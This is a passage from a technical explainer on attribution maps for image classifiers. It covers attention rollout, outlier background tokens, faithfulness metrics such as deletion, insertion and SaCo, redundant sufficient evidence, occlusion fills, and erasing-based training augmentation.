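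Mixing would explain both results, because tokens in earlier layers still correspond more closely to their own patches. But neither experiment measured mixing, and the additional layers may have helped in other ways. In Su and Luo's test, the map from the last eight layers covered the most of the object (59%), with slightly lower faithfulness (0.463) than the map from all twelve.

Combining maps across layers also introduces errors. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested several methods that multiply them, as rollout does, and found that repeatedly multiplying small numbers could shrink the values to nearly zero. One of these methods, ALTI-Rollout, produced nearly blank maps and did worse than a random map on one transformer, but was competitive on another.

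Plain rollout can't vanish in this way, because every row of its matrices sums to one and so does every row of their product. Its usual fault is instead over-smoothing, because multiplying many such matrices tends to even out the rows. Su and Luo list this as a common problem with rollout. The last layer's map can therefore be too concentrated while rollout from the same network is too flat.

### Background tokens with unusually large norms

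Some attention goes to patches of empty sky or wall for a reason unrelated to what those patches show. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that several large vision transformers turn around 2% of their patch tokens into outliers, whose vectors have a norm (length) roughly ten times the usual value. Most of these outliers lie in plain background areas, where a patch contains little information that its neighbours lack.

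The researchers trained simple classifiers on the outlier tokens to test what they contain. The classifiers predicted a patch's position and pixels less accurately from outliers than from ordinary patch tokens, but predicted the class of the whole image more accurately. They concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image. The large norm is a sign of this reuse and doesn't attract attention by itself, because a vision transformer rescales each token before it forms the queries and keys.

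Suppose that, for a photograph of a briard, the class token puts a large weight on a patch of sky that has become one of these outliers. The attention map correctly shows that the class token takes information from that position. But that information may have come from the dog, in which case the map is wrong about which pixels mattered. Slightly changing the patch's shade of blue might not change the logit at all.

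Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch, and retrained the networks. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became cleaner. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a small set of neurons that produce the outliers. Moving those neurons' activations to an extra, untrained token had a similar effect in networks that were already trained. This is stronger evidence about the cause than the cleaner maps alone, because it changes the suspected neurons' activations and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

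Some misplaced hot spots are not outliers of this kind. In the semiconductor wafer maps that the industrial audit examined, rollout repeatedly marked spots near the wafer's edge, whatever the defect. The researchers suspect the network responds to the boundary between the wafer and the empty background. That transformer was also very small, and in the model family that Darcet and colleagues studied most closely, outliers appeared only in the larger models.

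### Is rollout a good map or a bad one?

Two recent sets of tests seem to disagree about rollout. In the audit, researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on wafer maps, which are grids showing the failed chips on a silicon wafer. The network had to sort images of 64 by 64 pixels into nine classes, eight kinds of defect pattern and "none". For each of 198 test images, the researchers set pixels to zero in the order given by an attribution map and recorded the average probability of the predicted class. They also tested RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and gives high scores to regions that tend to be visible when the class probability is high. The scores below come from one trained network.

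| Map | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 |
| Rollout | 0.221 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Rollout did much better than a random order here. Removing the 5% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.36 on average, so a small part of the image had a large effect on this network.

Su and Luo got a less favourable result with a larger transformer and photographs. They compared rollout with three methods that use the gradient of the class score: an LRP-based method related to AttnLRP; AG-CAM, which weights attention by gradients; and their own BiCAM. The measure is again the difference between the two removal orders, so higher is better.

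| Map | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| LRP-based | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AG-CAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

Rollout came last on all three datasets, but its score of 0.269 is still well above chance. A random order should score about zero on this measure, because removing patches from either end of a random list has the same effect on average. Ayyar and colleagues compared two orders in a similar way, and their random map scored 0.02 on ImageNet. Rollout was also well above chance in the audit.

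The other methods in the two tests also differ. Grad-CAM was the audit's only gradient-based map for the wafer transformer, and there is good reason to doubt that it worked, since the audit's example map is blank. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch tokens receive no gradient. They instead took the gradient at the start of the last block and got the maps whose peaks fell inside the object's box 93% of the time.

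If the audit took its gradients at the end of the last layer, the blank map is expected. Patches would then be deleted in an arbitrary order, which would explain why the score of 0.492 is close to random. The score would be weak evidence about whether gradients are useful when they are available.

The two results are consistent if Grad-CAM is excluded. Rollout is better than chance in both, but worse than RISE in the audit and worse than the three gradient-based methods in Su and Luo's tests.

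Rollout may not do as well on other tasks as it did on wafers. Even on the same network, its deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693 when the audit blurred the highest-ranked pixels instead of setting them to zero. On photographs of manufactured objects, with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, it scored 0.770, against 0.656 for RISE and 0.857 for last-layer attention. Yet on these photographs rollout overlapped the outlines of the defects better than any other map in the audit, with an IoU of 0.244. Its maps were fairly good at finding the defects but poor at ranking the pixels that the network relied on.

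### Which step produces the errors?

The methods that improve on rollout change different steps of the calculation, so their results offer some evidence about where the errors arise.

Gradients make a map specific to one class. If rollout does worse because it lacks this specificity, its disadvantage should be greatest in photographs that contain several kinds of object. Su and Luo's results are consistent with this: rollout reached 70% of BiCAM's faithfulness on ImageNet, but only 32% on the VOC images with two classes and 41% on the COCO images. Because rollout ranks patches the same way for every class, it may rank patches on a cat first even when the map is meant to explain the dog class.

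However, BiCAM also includes the value vectors and adds layers together instead of multiplying them, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Mehri and colleagues tested methods that include other parts of each transformer block besides the attention weights. These methods still did poorly on unmodified images, and the researchers mainly blame the way they combine layers. One of them, DecompX, produced noisy maps when started from the earliest layers. It improved considerably when the researchers started it from each layer in turn, from the middle of the network onwards, and added up the resulting maps. So including more of each layer isn't enough if the method then combines the layers badly.

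Ayyar and colleagues place the problem in the averaging of heads. Some heads have nearly flat attention, and averaging them with the others weakens the strong signals. If one of twelve heads puts 60% of its weight on a patch and the other eleven spread theirs evenly over 196 patches, the average for that patch is only 5.5%. Their method, RFEM, keeps the heads apart while it multiplies the layers. It then keeps an entry of head $h$'s combined map $\hat A_h$ only if

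$$\hat A_h(i,j)\ge\mu_h+K\sigma_h,$$

where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that map and $K$ sets how unusual a value must be. Finally, it adds the filtered heads together, giving more weight to those with higher peaks.

On the photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering raised agreement with human gaze from 0.702 to 0.773. The deletion score improved less, from 0.345 to 0.323, and adding class gradients before the filter lowered it further, to 0.282. On SALICON, which has more crowded scenes, the deletion scores of all three versions were between 0.321 and 0.324. Flat heads therefore seem to account for some of the visible noise in rollout, but less of its unfaithfulness.

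The filter keeps rare, high values on the assumption that they are important. But a background token that stores information about the whole image could also attract an unusually high weight and pass the threshold. RFEM's treatment of heads is also questionable. It multiplies each head by the head with the same number in the next layer, but the numbering has no meaning across layers, because every head reads from tokens that already combine the output of all the heads in earlier layers.

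Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, examine the gradient itself. They write each layer as an operator $L(X)$ that depends on the input $X$ and is then applied to $X$. For attention, the operator consists of the attention weights together with the value and output projections. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

$$\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{what the layer does}}+\underbrace{\big(DL(X)\big)X}_{\text{how the layer would change}}.$$

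The second part of the gradient can be much larger than the first. Suppose a patch has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and its weight rises by 1 for every unit increase in its value. The gradient of weight times value, with respect to the value, is $0.5+1\times3=3.5$. Of this, 0.5 is the weight the network used for the image, and 3 comes from how fast that weight would change. Wróbel and colleagues argue that this second part is unstable under small changes to the image, and they discard it.

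Removing the unstable part of a map still leaves errors. In their example maps, a grid-like pattern stays visible, which they trace to the division of the image into patches and to the routes that attention takes between tokens. The pattern is much the same from one image to another, so it does little to explain why the network gave a particular answer. They suppress it by averaging over slightly altered copies of the image, since a pattern tied to the patch grid doesn't move with the object when the image rotates.

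Fixed patterns might also help explain why rollout's maps are stable but poor at locating objects. Of the thirteen methods that Nishankar and colleagues tested on a standard vision transformer, rollout changed least when they altered the image slightly, with a sensitivity of 0.090 against 0.186 for the next best. Yet the peak of its map was hardly more likely than a random point to lie in the object's box. A map that depended mostly on the architecture would have both properties, but their test didn't show whether rollout's maps resemble one another across different photographs.

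The part of the gradient that DAVE discards can reflect a real effect on the logit. For example, painting the briard's head grey may shift the class token's attention to the coat, and that shift is part of the effect on the logit. A method that holds the attention weights fixed leaves the shift out. Averaging over altered copies of the image recovers some of it, but only for changes much smaller than hiding the dog's head.

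## How can one tell whether a small map is incomplete or correct?

If a map marks only a briard's head, one has to hide parts of the photograph and record the network's output to find out whether the map has left out evidence. The simplest test is to hide one part at a time, but this fails if the network can recognise the dog from either its head or its tail alone.

### Three models behind one map

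Let $h$ be 1 if the head is visible and 0 if not, and define $t$ the same way for the tail. Model 1 outputs $h$, so it uses only the head. Model 2 outputs $0.5h+0.5t$, so each part contributes up to half the score. Model 3 outputs $\max(h,t)$, so either part alone is enough for an output of 1. All three models output 1 for the full photograph, and the same head-only map could accompany any of them.

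| | Model 1: $h$ | Model 2: $0.5h+0.5t$ | Model 3: $\max(h,t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from hiding the head | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop from hiding the tail | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop from hiding both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the head | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the tail | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the output when the regions appear one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In Model 3, whichever part appears first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

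Hiding one part at a time works for Models 1 and 2, but for Model 3 it gives zero for both parts, as if the model used neither. Shapley values credit both parts, but they are the same for Models 2 and 3, so they don't reveal that hiding the head halves the output of Model 2 and has no effect on Model 3.

Two tests of the marked area together distinguish the three models. Hiding everything except the head tests whether the head is sufficient for the output, and hiding only the head tests whether it is necessary. Model 1 outputs 1 with only the head visible and 0 with only the head hidden. Model 2 outputs 0.5 in both tests, and Model 3 outputs 1 in both.

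Real outputs are rarely all or nothing, so the definitions need a cut-off. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $I$ for the whole image. Then

$$S\text{ is sufficient if }f(S)\ge0.9\,f(I),\qquad S\text{ is necessary if }f(I\setminus S)<0.9\,f(I).$$

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a factor of 0.9 for sufficiency, but another high fraction would also work. By these definitions, the head is both necessary and sufficient in Model 1, so the map is complete. In Model 2 the head is necessary but not sufficient, so the map is missing something. In Model 3 it is sufficient but not necessary, so the map shows one of two sufficient sets.

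The whole photograph normally passes both tests, so the tests are informative only for small sets of pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set of pixels complete if it is both sufficient and necessary, and gives algorithms that approximate such sets by querying the classifier, without using its internals.

Model 3 also shows a problem with defining evidence coverage by counting the regions whose alteration changes the output. Altering only the head or only the tail leaves the output unchanged, so there would be no evidence to cover. One fix is to count a region if altering it changes the output in at least one state of the other regions. For example, the head counts because altering it changes the output when the tail is already hidden. The tail also counts under this definition, so the head-only map covers half the evidence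 in Model 3, as it does in Model 2.

Whether that is a fault in Model 3's map depends on what the reader wants to know. The map correctly shows a region that was enough for the model to reach its answer, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that covering the head would change the answer.

### Redundant evidence in image classifiers

Shitole and colleagues looked for behaviour like Model 3's in a real network by searching for sufficient sets directly. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into 49 patches and looked for the smallest combinations that, with the other patches hidden, kept at least 90% of the probability a VGG network gave the full image. Trying every combination would take too long, so they started from the highest-scoring patches of an attribution map, added one patch at a time and kept only the most promising combinations at each step.

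For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough to preserve the network's answer. The ten highest-scoring patches of a Grad-CAM map were enough for only about 50%. So for about 30% of the images, ten patches could have preserved the answer, but Grad-CAM scored the wrong ones highest.

Their figures for the number of separate sufficient sets per image are harder to use because two summaries of the same search disagree. In one, images have an average of 1.87 sets with no patch in common, and the most frequent number is 2. In the other, 79% of images have only one such set and 18% have two to four. If two sets may share one patch, 31% of images have two to five. By the lower figures, behaviour like Model 3's is common but far from universal in this network. The search could also miss sets, particularly any far from the patches where it started.

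Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on thirteen networks with 5,000 ImageNet images. They also removed patches one by one from each sufficient set and counted the smaller subsets that kept at least half the original probability. If there are many such subsets, the output declines gradually as patches are removed, as in Model 2. They call this behaviour compositional. They call networks with many small sufficient sets disjunctive, and these are closer to Model 3.

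| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50-D, modern augmentation | 9.9 | 6.0 | 332 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

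A network can show both kinds of behaviour: ConvNeXt has many sufficient sets and also declines gradually. Part of the difference in the last column arises because networks that need larger sets have more subsets to count. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller subsets, while a set of six has 62. Jiang and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to the normalisation layer, and less to whether a network uses attention or convolution. They report that batch normalisation makes networks less compositional.

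Of the two ResNet-50 rows, the version trained with modern augmentation had more sufficient sets, and they were smaller. A network can therefore have more sets of evidence to choose from while needing less evidence at any one time, so a map of it could reasonably be narrow or wide.

*ViT-CX* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes redundancy in vision transformers as causal overdetermination. Its method makes masks from the contents of the patch tokens, applies each mask to the image and records the probability of the class. For the standard ViT-B/16, it uses an average of 63 masks per image. In 20.95% of ImageNet validation images, the average class probability over the masks was above 0.9, so most masks left enough of the image for a confident answer.

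The masks are soft, so they dim regions instead of removing them, and different masks can keep much of the same area visible. The 20.95% is therefore not the share of images with separate sufficient sets. But it suggests that hiding moderate amounts of these images has little effect, which makes single-region tests unreliable.

Redundancy also distorts maps that add up scores over masks. Suppose 60 masks all score 0.95, and one pixel is visible in 50 of them while another is visible in 20. Their totals are 47.5 and 19, so the first pixel looks more important even though the masks all scored the same. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that show it gives 0.95 for both. When Xie and colleagues left out this correction on another transformer, DeiT-B, their maps' deletion score worsened from 0.211 to 0.303, and the share of maps whose peak fell inside the object's box dropped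 from 87% to 74%.

A single heat-map does not show such redundancy. Shitole and colleagues showed people two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one the network would classify more confidently. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that people were right 57% of the time on this kind of task, and that Grad-CAM maps did not help them. Their accuracy rose to 86% when they saw several sufficient sets and the effect of removing patches from each. The test used images that had more than one sufficient set, so it provides little evidence about images like Model 1's.

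### Sufficient sets can be very small

Marking a sufficient set is not enough to show that a map is correct. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Starting from a full image, they repeatedly removed whichever pixel reduced the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. These 51 or so pixels were usually scattered, and people could not make out an object in them.

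The networks classified these remnants as accurately as full images, and slightly more confidently, but other networks classified them poorly. One ResNet-18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different starting point, reached only 25.8% on them (guessing would give 10%). A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient for one network without making the object recognisable to other networks, let alone to people.

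Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only these remaining pixels, with little loss of accuracy. They conclude that the pixels contain real regularities of the dataset. Another possible explanation is that the choice of pixels itself reveals the class, since they were selected to preserve the first network's prediction. The new networks could then learn from the pattern of visible pixels as well as their colours.

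*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) instead builds sufficiency into the classifier. One network produces a mask for each image, random noise with the same mean and spread as the image replaces the masked regions, and a second network classifies the result. The two networks train together, and the classifier sees both masked and unmasked images during training, so masked images are not new to it at test time. On ImageNet, it reached 68.0% accuracy with masks and 69.8% without, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary network of the same design.

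The classifier receives only the masked image, so that image is sufficient for its prediction by construction. But the network that produces the mask sees the whole image, so the mask's shape could pass on information about the class, much as with the CIFAR-10 remnants. The mask's size depends on the training penalty that keeps masks sparse, so it isn't evidence about the classifier. When Formby and colleagues removed the penalty, the masks kept the whole image. On ultrasound scans, removing the black border satisfied most of the penalty, and the masks stayed broad over the scan itself.

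A mask can show features sufficient for a prediction and still omit others that contributed. If the masked and unmasked predictions differ, something outside the mask must have affected the unmasked one. If they agree, the mask may still be incomplete. In Model 3, for example, a mask that keeps only the head gives the same output as the full photograph, even though the model can also use the tail.

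### Measures of coverage

The simplest way to measure coverage is to apply a cut-off to the map and compare the marked area with a box or an outline of the object, using object coverage or IoU. The result can depend on the cut-off, as it did when a class activation map lost the body at 15% of the peak but kept it at 10%. To address this, researchers can report the score over a range of cut-offs or give every map the same marked area. A box is a poorer target than an outline because it also includes background, such as the space between the dog's legs.

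Neither precaution lets researchers distinguish a correct small map from an incomplete one, because a head-only map has the same object coverage for Model 1 as for Model 2. To measure evidence coverage, researchers would have to compare the map with the regions identified by interventions instead of the object's outline.

The pointing game checks only whether a map's highest point falls in the object's box. It needs no cut-off, but it is easy to pass. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of their eight networks (Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT).

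They therefore also used the energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the map's total score lies on the object:

$$\text{EBPG}=\frac{\sum_{x\in O}M(x)}{\sum_{x}M(x)},$$

where $M(x)$ is the map's score at pixel $x$ and $O$ is the object's exact outline. On the three networks where Grad-CAM had scored 1.00, it now scored between 0.51 and 0.60. No method they tested with this measure scored above 0.60 on any network, against 0.18 for a random map. Grad-CAM's apparent lead also shrank. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise alters the image, equalled or beat it on five of the eight networks.

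The energy-based score measures precision, although it appears among coverage measures. A map scores 1 whether its heat is all on the briard's head or spread evenly over the whole dog. The effective heat ratio repeats a similar calculation at a series of cut-offs, each time taking the share of the remaining heat inside the object's box, and summarises the results as an area under a curve. This removes the dependence on one cut-off, but it doesn't penalise a map for missing the body either. Both scores need to be reported with object coverage, since low precision and low coverage are different faults.

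### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test usually removes the most relevant regions first, and its score is the area under the curve of the model's output. A low score is good because the output should fall quickly. If the test removes the least relevant regions first, a high score is good because the output should stay high for as long as possible. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds regions, starting with the most relevant. A high score is good because these regions should restore the output quickly.

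With $T$ equal steps and output $f_i$ after step $i$, the area is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left(f_i+f_{i+1}\right).$$

Applying this to a map that ranks the briard's head above its tail gives the following scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For Models 2 and 3, a map that ranked the tail first would get the same scores. No map of Model 3 could improve on its poor deletion score of 0.75, because the output stays at 1 until both parts are gone. Model 3's insertion score, however, is as good as Model 1's. A poor deletion score together with a good insertion score is therefore a sign of redundancy, so reporting both partly answers the objection that redundancy hides causes. The table also shows why deletion scores from different networks are hard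 to compare, a problem that a variant called Inter-Model Deletion is meant to address.

Both tests depend only on the order of the regions. A map that gives the tail a score of zero does as well as one that scores it just below the head, so neither test directly detects that a map has left the tail out. A more direct check is to keep only the marked area and then hide only that area. Searching for other sufficient sets, as Shitole and colleagues did, can reveal what else the network could have used, but it takes much more computation.

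On real images, deletion and insertion can disagree for a different reason. Xie and colleagues tested integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. On ViT-B/16, the method had a better deletion score than attention rollout (0.184 against 0.251) but a far worse insertion score (0.263 against 0.517). The highest point of its map fell inside the object's bounding box only 11% of the time, against 61% for rollout.

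Gradient maps of this kind tend to be speckled. Deleting scattered pixels damages many patches at once, so the class probability may fall quickly wherever the pixels are. If so, the good deletion score reflects this damage more than the map's accuracy. Restoring scattered pixels raises the probability little until most of the image is back.

### Can the tests recognise a random map?

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) checked for this problem in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* by comparing ten attribution methods with a map of random numbers, using three vision transformers and three image collections. On four common measures that remove pixels cumulatively, the random map did about as well as several advanced methods and beat some of them.

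In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the order came from an advanced method, raw attention or random numbers. Little confidence was left to lose after that, so the order of the remaining pixels hardly mattered. The direction of removal mattered a great deal, since integrated gradients came out best under the three measures that remove the most important pixels first and worst under the one that removes the least important first.

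They propose the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, which removes groups of pixels separately instead of cumulatively. It sorts the pixels by their score in the map and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size. For each group $i$, it takes the total score $s_i$ and the drop in the predicted class's probability, $d_i$, when the image's average colour replaces that group alone. It then compares every pair of groups:

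$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }d_i\ge d_j\\-1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively. The top group has a larger effect than each of the others, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The middle group has a higher score than the bottom one but a smaller effect, which subtracts their difference of 2. The coefficient is $(3+5-2)/10=0.6$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random map should score about zero on average.

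SaCo accounts for how far apart a map's scores are, unlike a deletion curve. In Wu and colleagues' tests with ten groups on ImageNet, last-layer attention scored 0.18. Combining all layers raised the score to 0.25, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.38, and doing both raised it to 0.46. These results agree with evidence from other tests that attention weights alone leave out much of what affects the output.

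A score near zero for random maps is a reasonable requirement. SaCo meets it, but so does Su and Luo's measure, which is the difference between the two removal orders. A measure can also meet this requirement and still rank maps incorrectly.

SaCo also depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT, one of the ten methods, ranked sixth with 5 groups, just behind raw attention, but second with 20 groups, scoring 0.362 against 0.365 for the best method. Wu and colleagues say the right number depends on the purpose of the evaluation, which leaves researchers free to choose the number after seeing the results.

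SaCo does not solve the problem of redundancy either. A map that scores the head 1 and the tail 0 gets a coefficient of 1 for all three models, because SaCo counts equal drops as agreement. A tail-only map would also get 1 for Models 2 and 3. In a real network the two drops would seldom be exactly equal, so for Model 3 a tiny difference between them could decide whether a map scored 1 or −1.

Other measures may not distinguish between methods at all. Nishankar and colleagues used faithfulness correlation, which hides small random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total score in the map with the resulting drop in the model's output. The averages for every method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p=0.57$). They hid 224 pixels at a time, less than half a per cent of the image, which may have been too few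 to affect the output. They did not try larger sets, and they limit their conclusion to this standard setting.

### What should replace the hidden regions?

All these tests replace a region of the image with something else. A photograph with a black square over the head is unlike the images in an ordinary training set, so the network may respond to the square as well as to the missing head.

Xie and colleagues tested a transformer that identified a goldfish with a probability of 0.998. When they blacked out the fish and left the background, the probability was still 0.973, because the black area had the shape of a goldfish. After they added random noise to the blacked-out area, the probability fell to 0.005. With the black fill alone, they would have attributed nearly all the evidence for "goldfish" to the background.

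Noise worked here because it broke up the silhouette, and the same noise had almost no effect when the fish was visible. Blurring, another common fill, avoids sharp edges that the network might detect as features, but it can leave enough colour and shape to identify the object. Transformers also allow attention masking, which excludes the hidden patches from the attention calculation instead of filling them.

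Poolpol and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in a breast MRI study. They used a transformer that classifies scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test, where lower scores are better, on 116 scans with four ways of hiding patches. The black and white fills were more extreme than any value in the test scans, while the darkest-value fill used the lowest intensity in each scan. Gradient rollout is attention rollout with gradients added, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

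| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

The best map was only 0.009 better than random with the black fill, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. The black-fill scores are all close to one third, the score expected from guessing among three classes. Perhaps blacking out the first few patches, whichever they were, was enough to make the network's confidence collapse.

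The order of the best two methods also changes with the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap for every fill, so that change may be noise. There is much stronger evidence that the fill affects the results in the fact that no method is clearly different from random with the black fill. A researcher who had tried only that fill could have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking, partly because it separates the methods better. Better separation alone can't show that a fill is right, since a fill could exaggerate the differences between methods. The stronger argument is that attention masking adds no false colours or edges. However, the network's training may not have included images with missing patches, and convolutional networks have no direct equivalent of attention masking.

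Whether the gradient-based maps were class-specific mattered almost as much in the same study. Because last-layer attention and rollout aren't specific to a class, the researchers also averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Under attention masking, this worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and gradient rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of the apparent advantage of gradients on this task therefore came from targeting a specific class.

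The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. This low accuracy makes it uncertain whether the same gaps would appear in a more confident network. It doesn't invalidate a faithfulness test, because a map should also reflect the reasons for wrong answers.

Retraining addresses more thoroughly the objection that masked images are unfamiliar to the network. In remove-and-retrain, researchers remove the regions a map ranks highest from the training and test images, train a new network on the remainder, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues note that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test. They add that filling the removed regions with a fixed value can still confound the results, and that a later procedure, ROAD, replaces the removed pixels with values closer to those of natural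 images.

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose someone removes the head from every picture of a briard and retrains Models 1, 2 and 3. If the tail identifies the breed equally well, all three new models can learn to use it, and accuracy may not fall. The unchanged accuracy would be badly misleading about the original Model 1, which used only the head.

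## How does augmentation during training widen the maps?

Since 2017, researchers have tried to make networks use more of each object by altering the training images. A correct map of such a network would mark more of the object too. They have used two kinds of augmentation: erasing, which hides part of an image and keeps its label, and mixing, which combines two images and usually mixes their labels in the same proportion.

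Most of this work measures success by localisation. A program applies a cut-off to the map, draws a box around the largest marked area and compares it with one drawn by a person. The box usually counts as correct if their IoU is above 50%. Like object coverage, this score doesn't show whether the network uses the marked regions.

### Hiding patches at random

*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) divides each training image into a grid of square patches and hides each patch with a probability of one half. For a 224-pixel image with 56-pixel patches, about eight of the 16 patches stay visible. The hidden patches change each time the image appears in training, but the label stays the same. The test images are complete.

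Removing parts of the training images works against loss saturation. Suppose a briard's head fills one patch and gives a margin of 5 by itself, so the slope of the loss is only 0.0067. If augmentation removes the head from half of the copies, the margin in those copies is near zero and the slope is near 0.5, which makes the average slope over all copies about 0.25. Half of the coat is also missing on average, but the coat's weight still grows about 19 times as fast as on complete images.

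Hiding only part of the head seems to weaken its evidence enough to widen the map. A head 48 pixels wide fills at least nine 16-pixel patches, and random hiding removes all nine in only one copy out of 512. Yet training with 16-pixel patches raised the share of correct boxes on ImageNet from 54.9% to 57.9% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With 32-pixel patches, the best size, the share reached 58.8%.

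For GoogLeNet, a later network, 32-pixel patches raised the share from 58.4% to 60.3%. Classification accuracy fell by 2.3 points for AlexNet and 1.3 for GoogLeNet. Singh and Lee suggest that a network that never receives a complete image may fail to learn how some parts go together.

The hidden patches were filled with the dataset's average colour. A first-layer filter's output on a hidden patch then equals its average output elsewhere, so its activations during training resemble those on complete test images.

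Two comparisons help to explain the gain. When Singh and Lee replaced average pooling with max pooling, which passes on only the strongest cell of each feature map, training on complete images gave 50.4% correct boxes and hiding raised this to 59.3%. With max pooling, the network gains little from finding a second part while the first is visible, so it makes sense that hiding helped more there. Dropping half of the individual pixels, which leaves the head recognisable, gave 53.5% at best, below the result for complete images with average pooling.

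A few months later, DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, hid a single square of fixed size by setting its pixels to zero. The square's centre can lie anywhere in the image, so part of the square often falls outside. The label again stays the same. They aimed to improve classification, and Cutout lowered a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 from 4.7% to 4.0%.

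Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a point, then fell below that of ordinary training. The best side length was 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 8 on CIFAR-100, which has similar images but 100 classes. The paper suggests that distinguishing many similar classes depends more on small details and less on context.

DeVries and Taylor first tried choosing which part of each image to erase. They stored the most strongly activated feature map for each image and, the next time the image appeared in training, hid the area where that map exceeded its mean. The hidden area often covered heads, legs or wheels. They dropped this method because erasing random squares improved accuracy just as much.

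### Using the map to choose what to hide

In 2017, Wei and colleagues introduced adversarial erasing, which targets the image regions it erases. Singh and Lee describe it as training a series of networks, each using the previous network's output to locate object parts. This takes more computation than training one network and requires a separate saliency detector to refine the results.

*MinMaxCAM* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) describes two later methods that need only one network. ACoL (2018) has two classifiers and uses the map from one to suppress the most discriminative region for the other, which then has to use other regions. During training, ADL (2019), an attention-based dropout layer, randomly either drops the most active region of the feature maps or multiplies them by an attention mask.

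Hu, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *See Better Before Looking Closer*, presented WS-DAN, which uses a module with 32 attention maps of the kind that Rao and colleagues describe. For each training image, the method picks one map $A_k$ at random and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$A_k^*=\frac{A_k-\min(A_k)}{\max(A_k)-\min(A_k)}.$$

Attention dropping hides every position where $A_k^*$ is above 0.5. Attention cropping draws a box around those positions and enlarges the contents to fill the input. Both keep the original label, and the network trains on both the original and altered images.

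An additional loss pulls the features collected by each map $k$ towards their running average, so that the map stays on the same part, such as a bird's head, from one image to the next. Several maps could still cover the head, so Hu and colleagues introduced dropping to discourage this.

The comparison of guided and random augmentation used CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The baseline in the table already includes the attention module.

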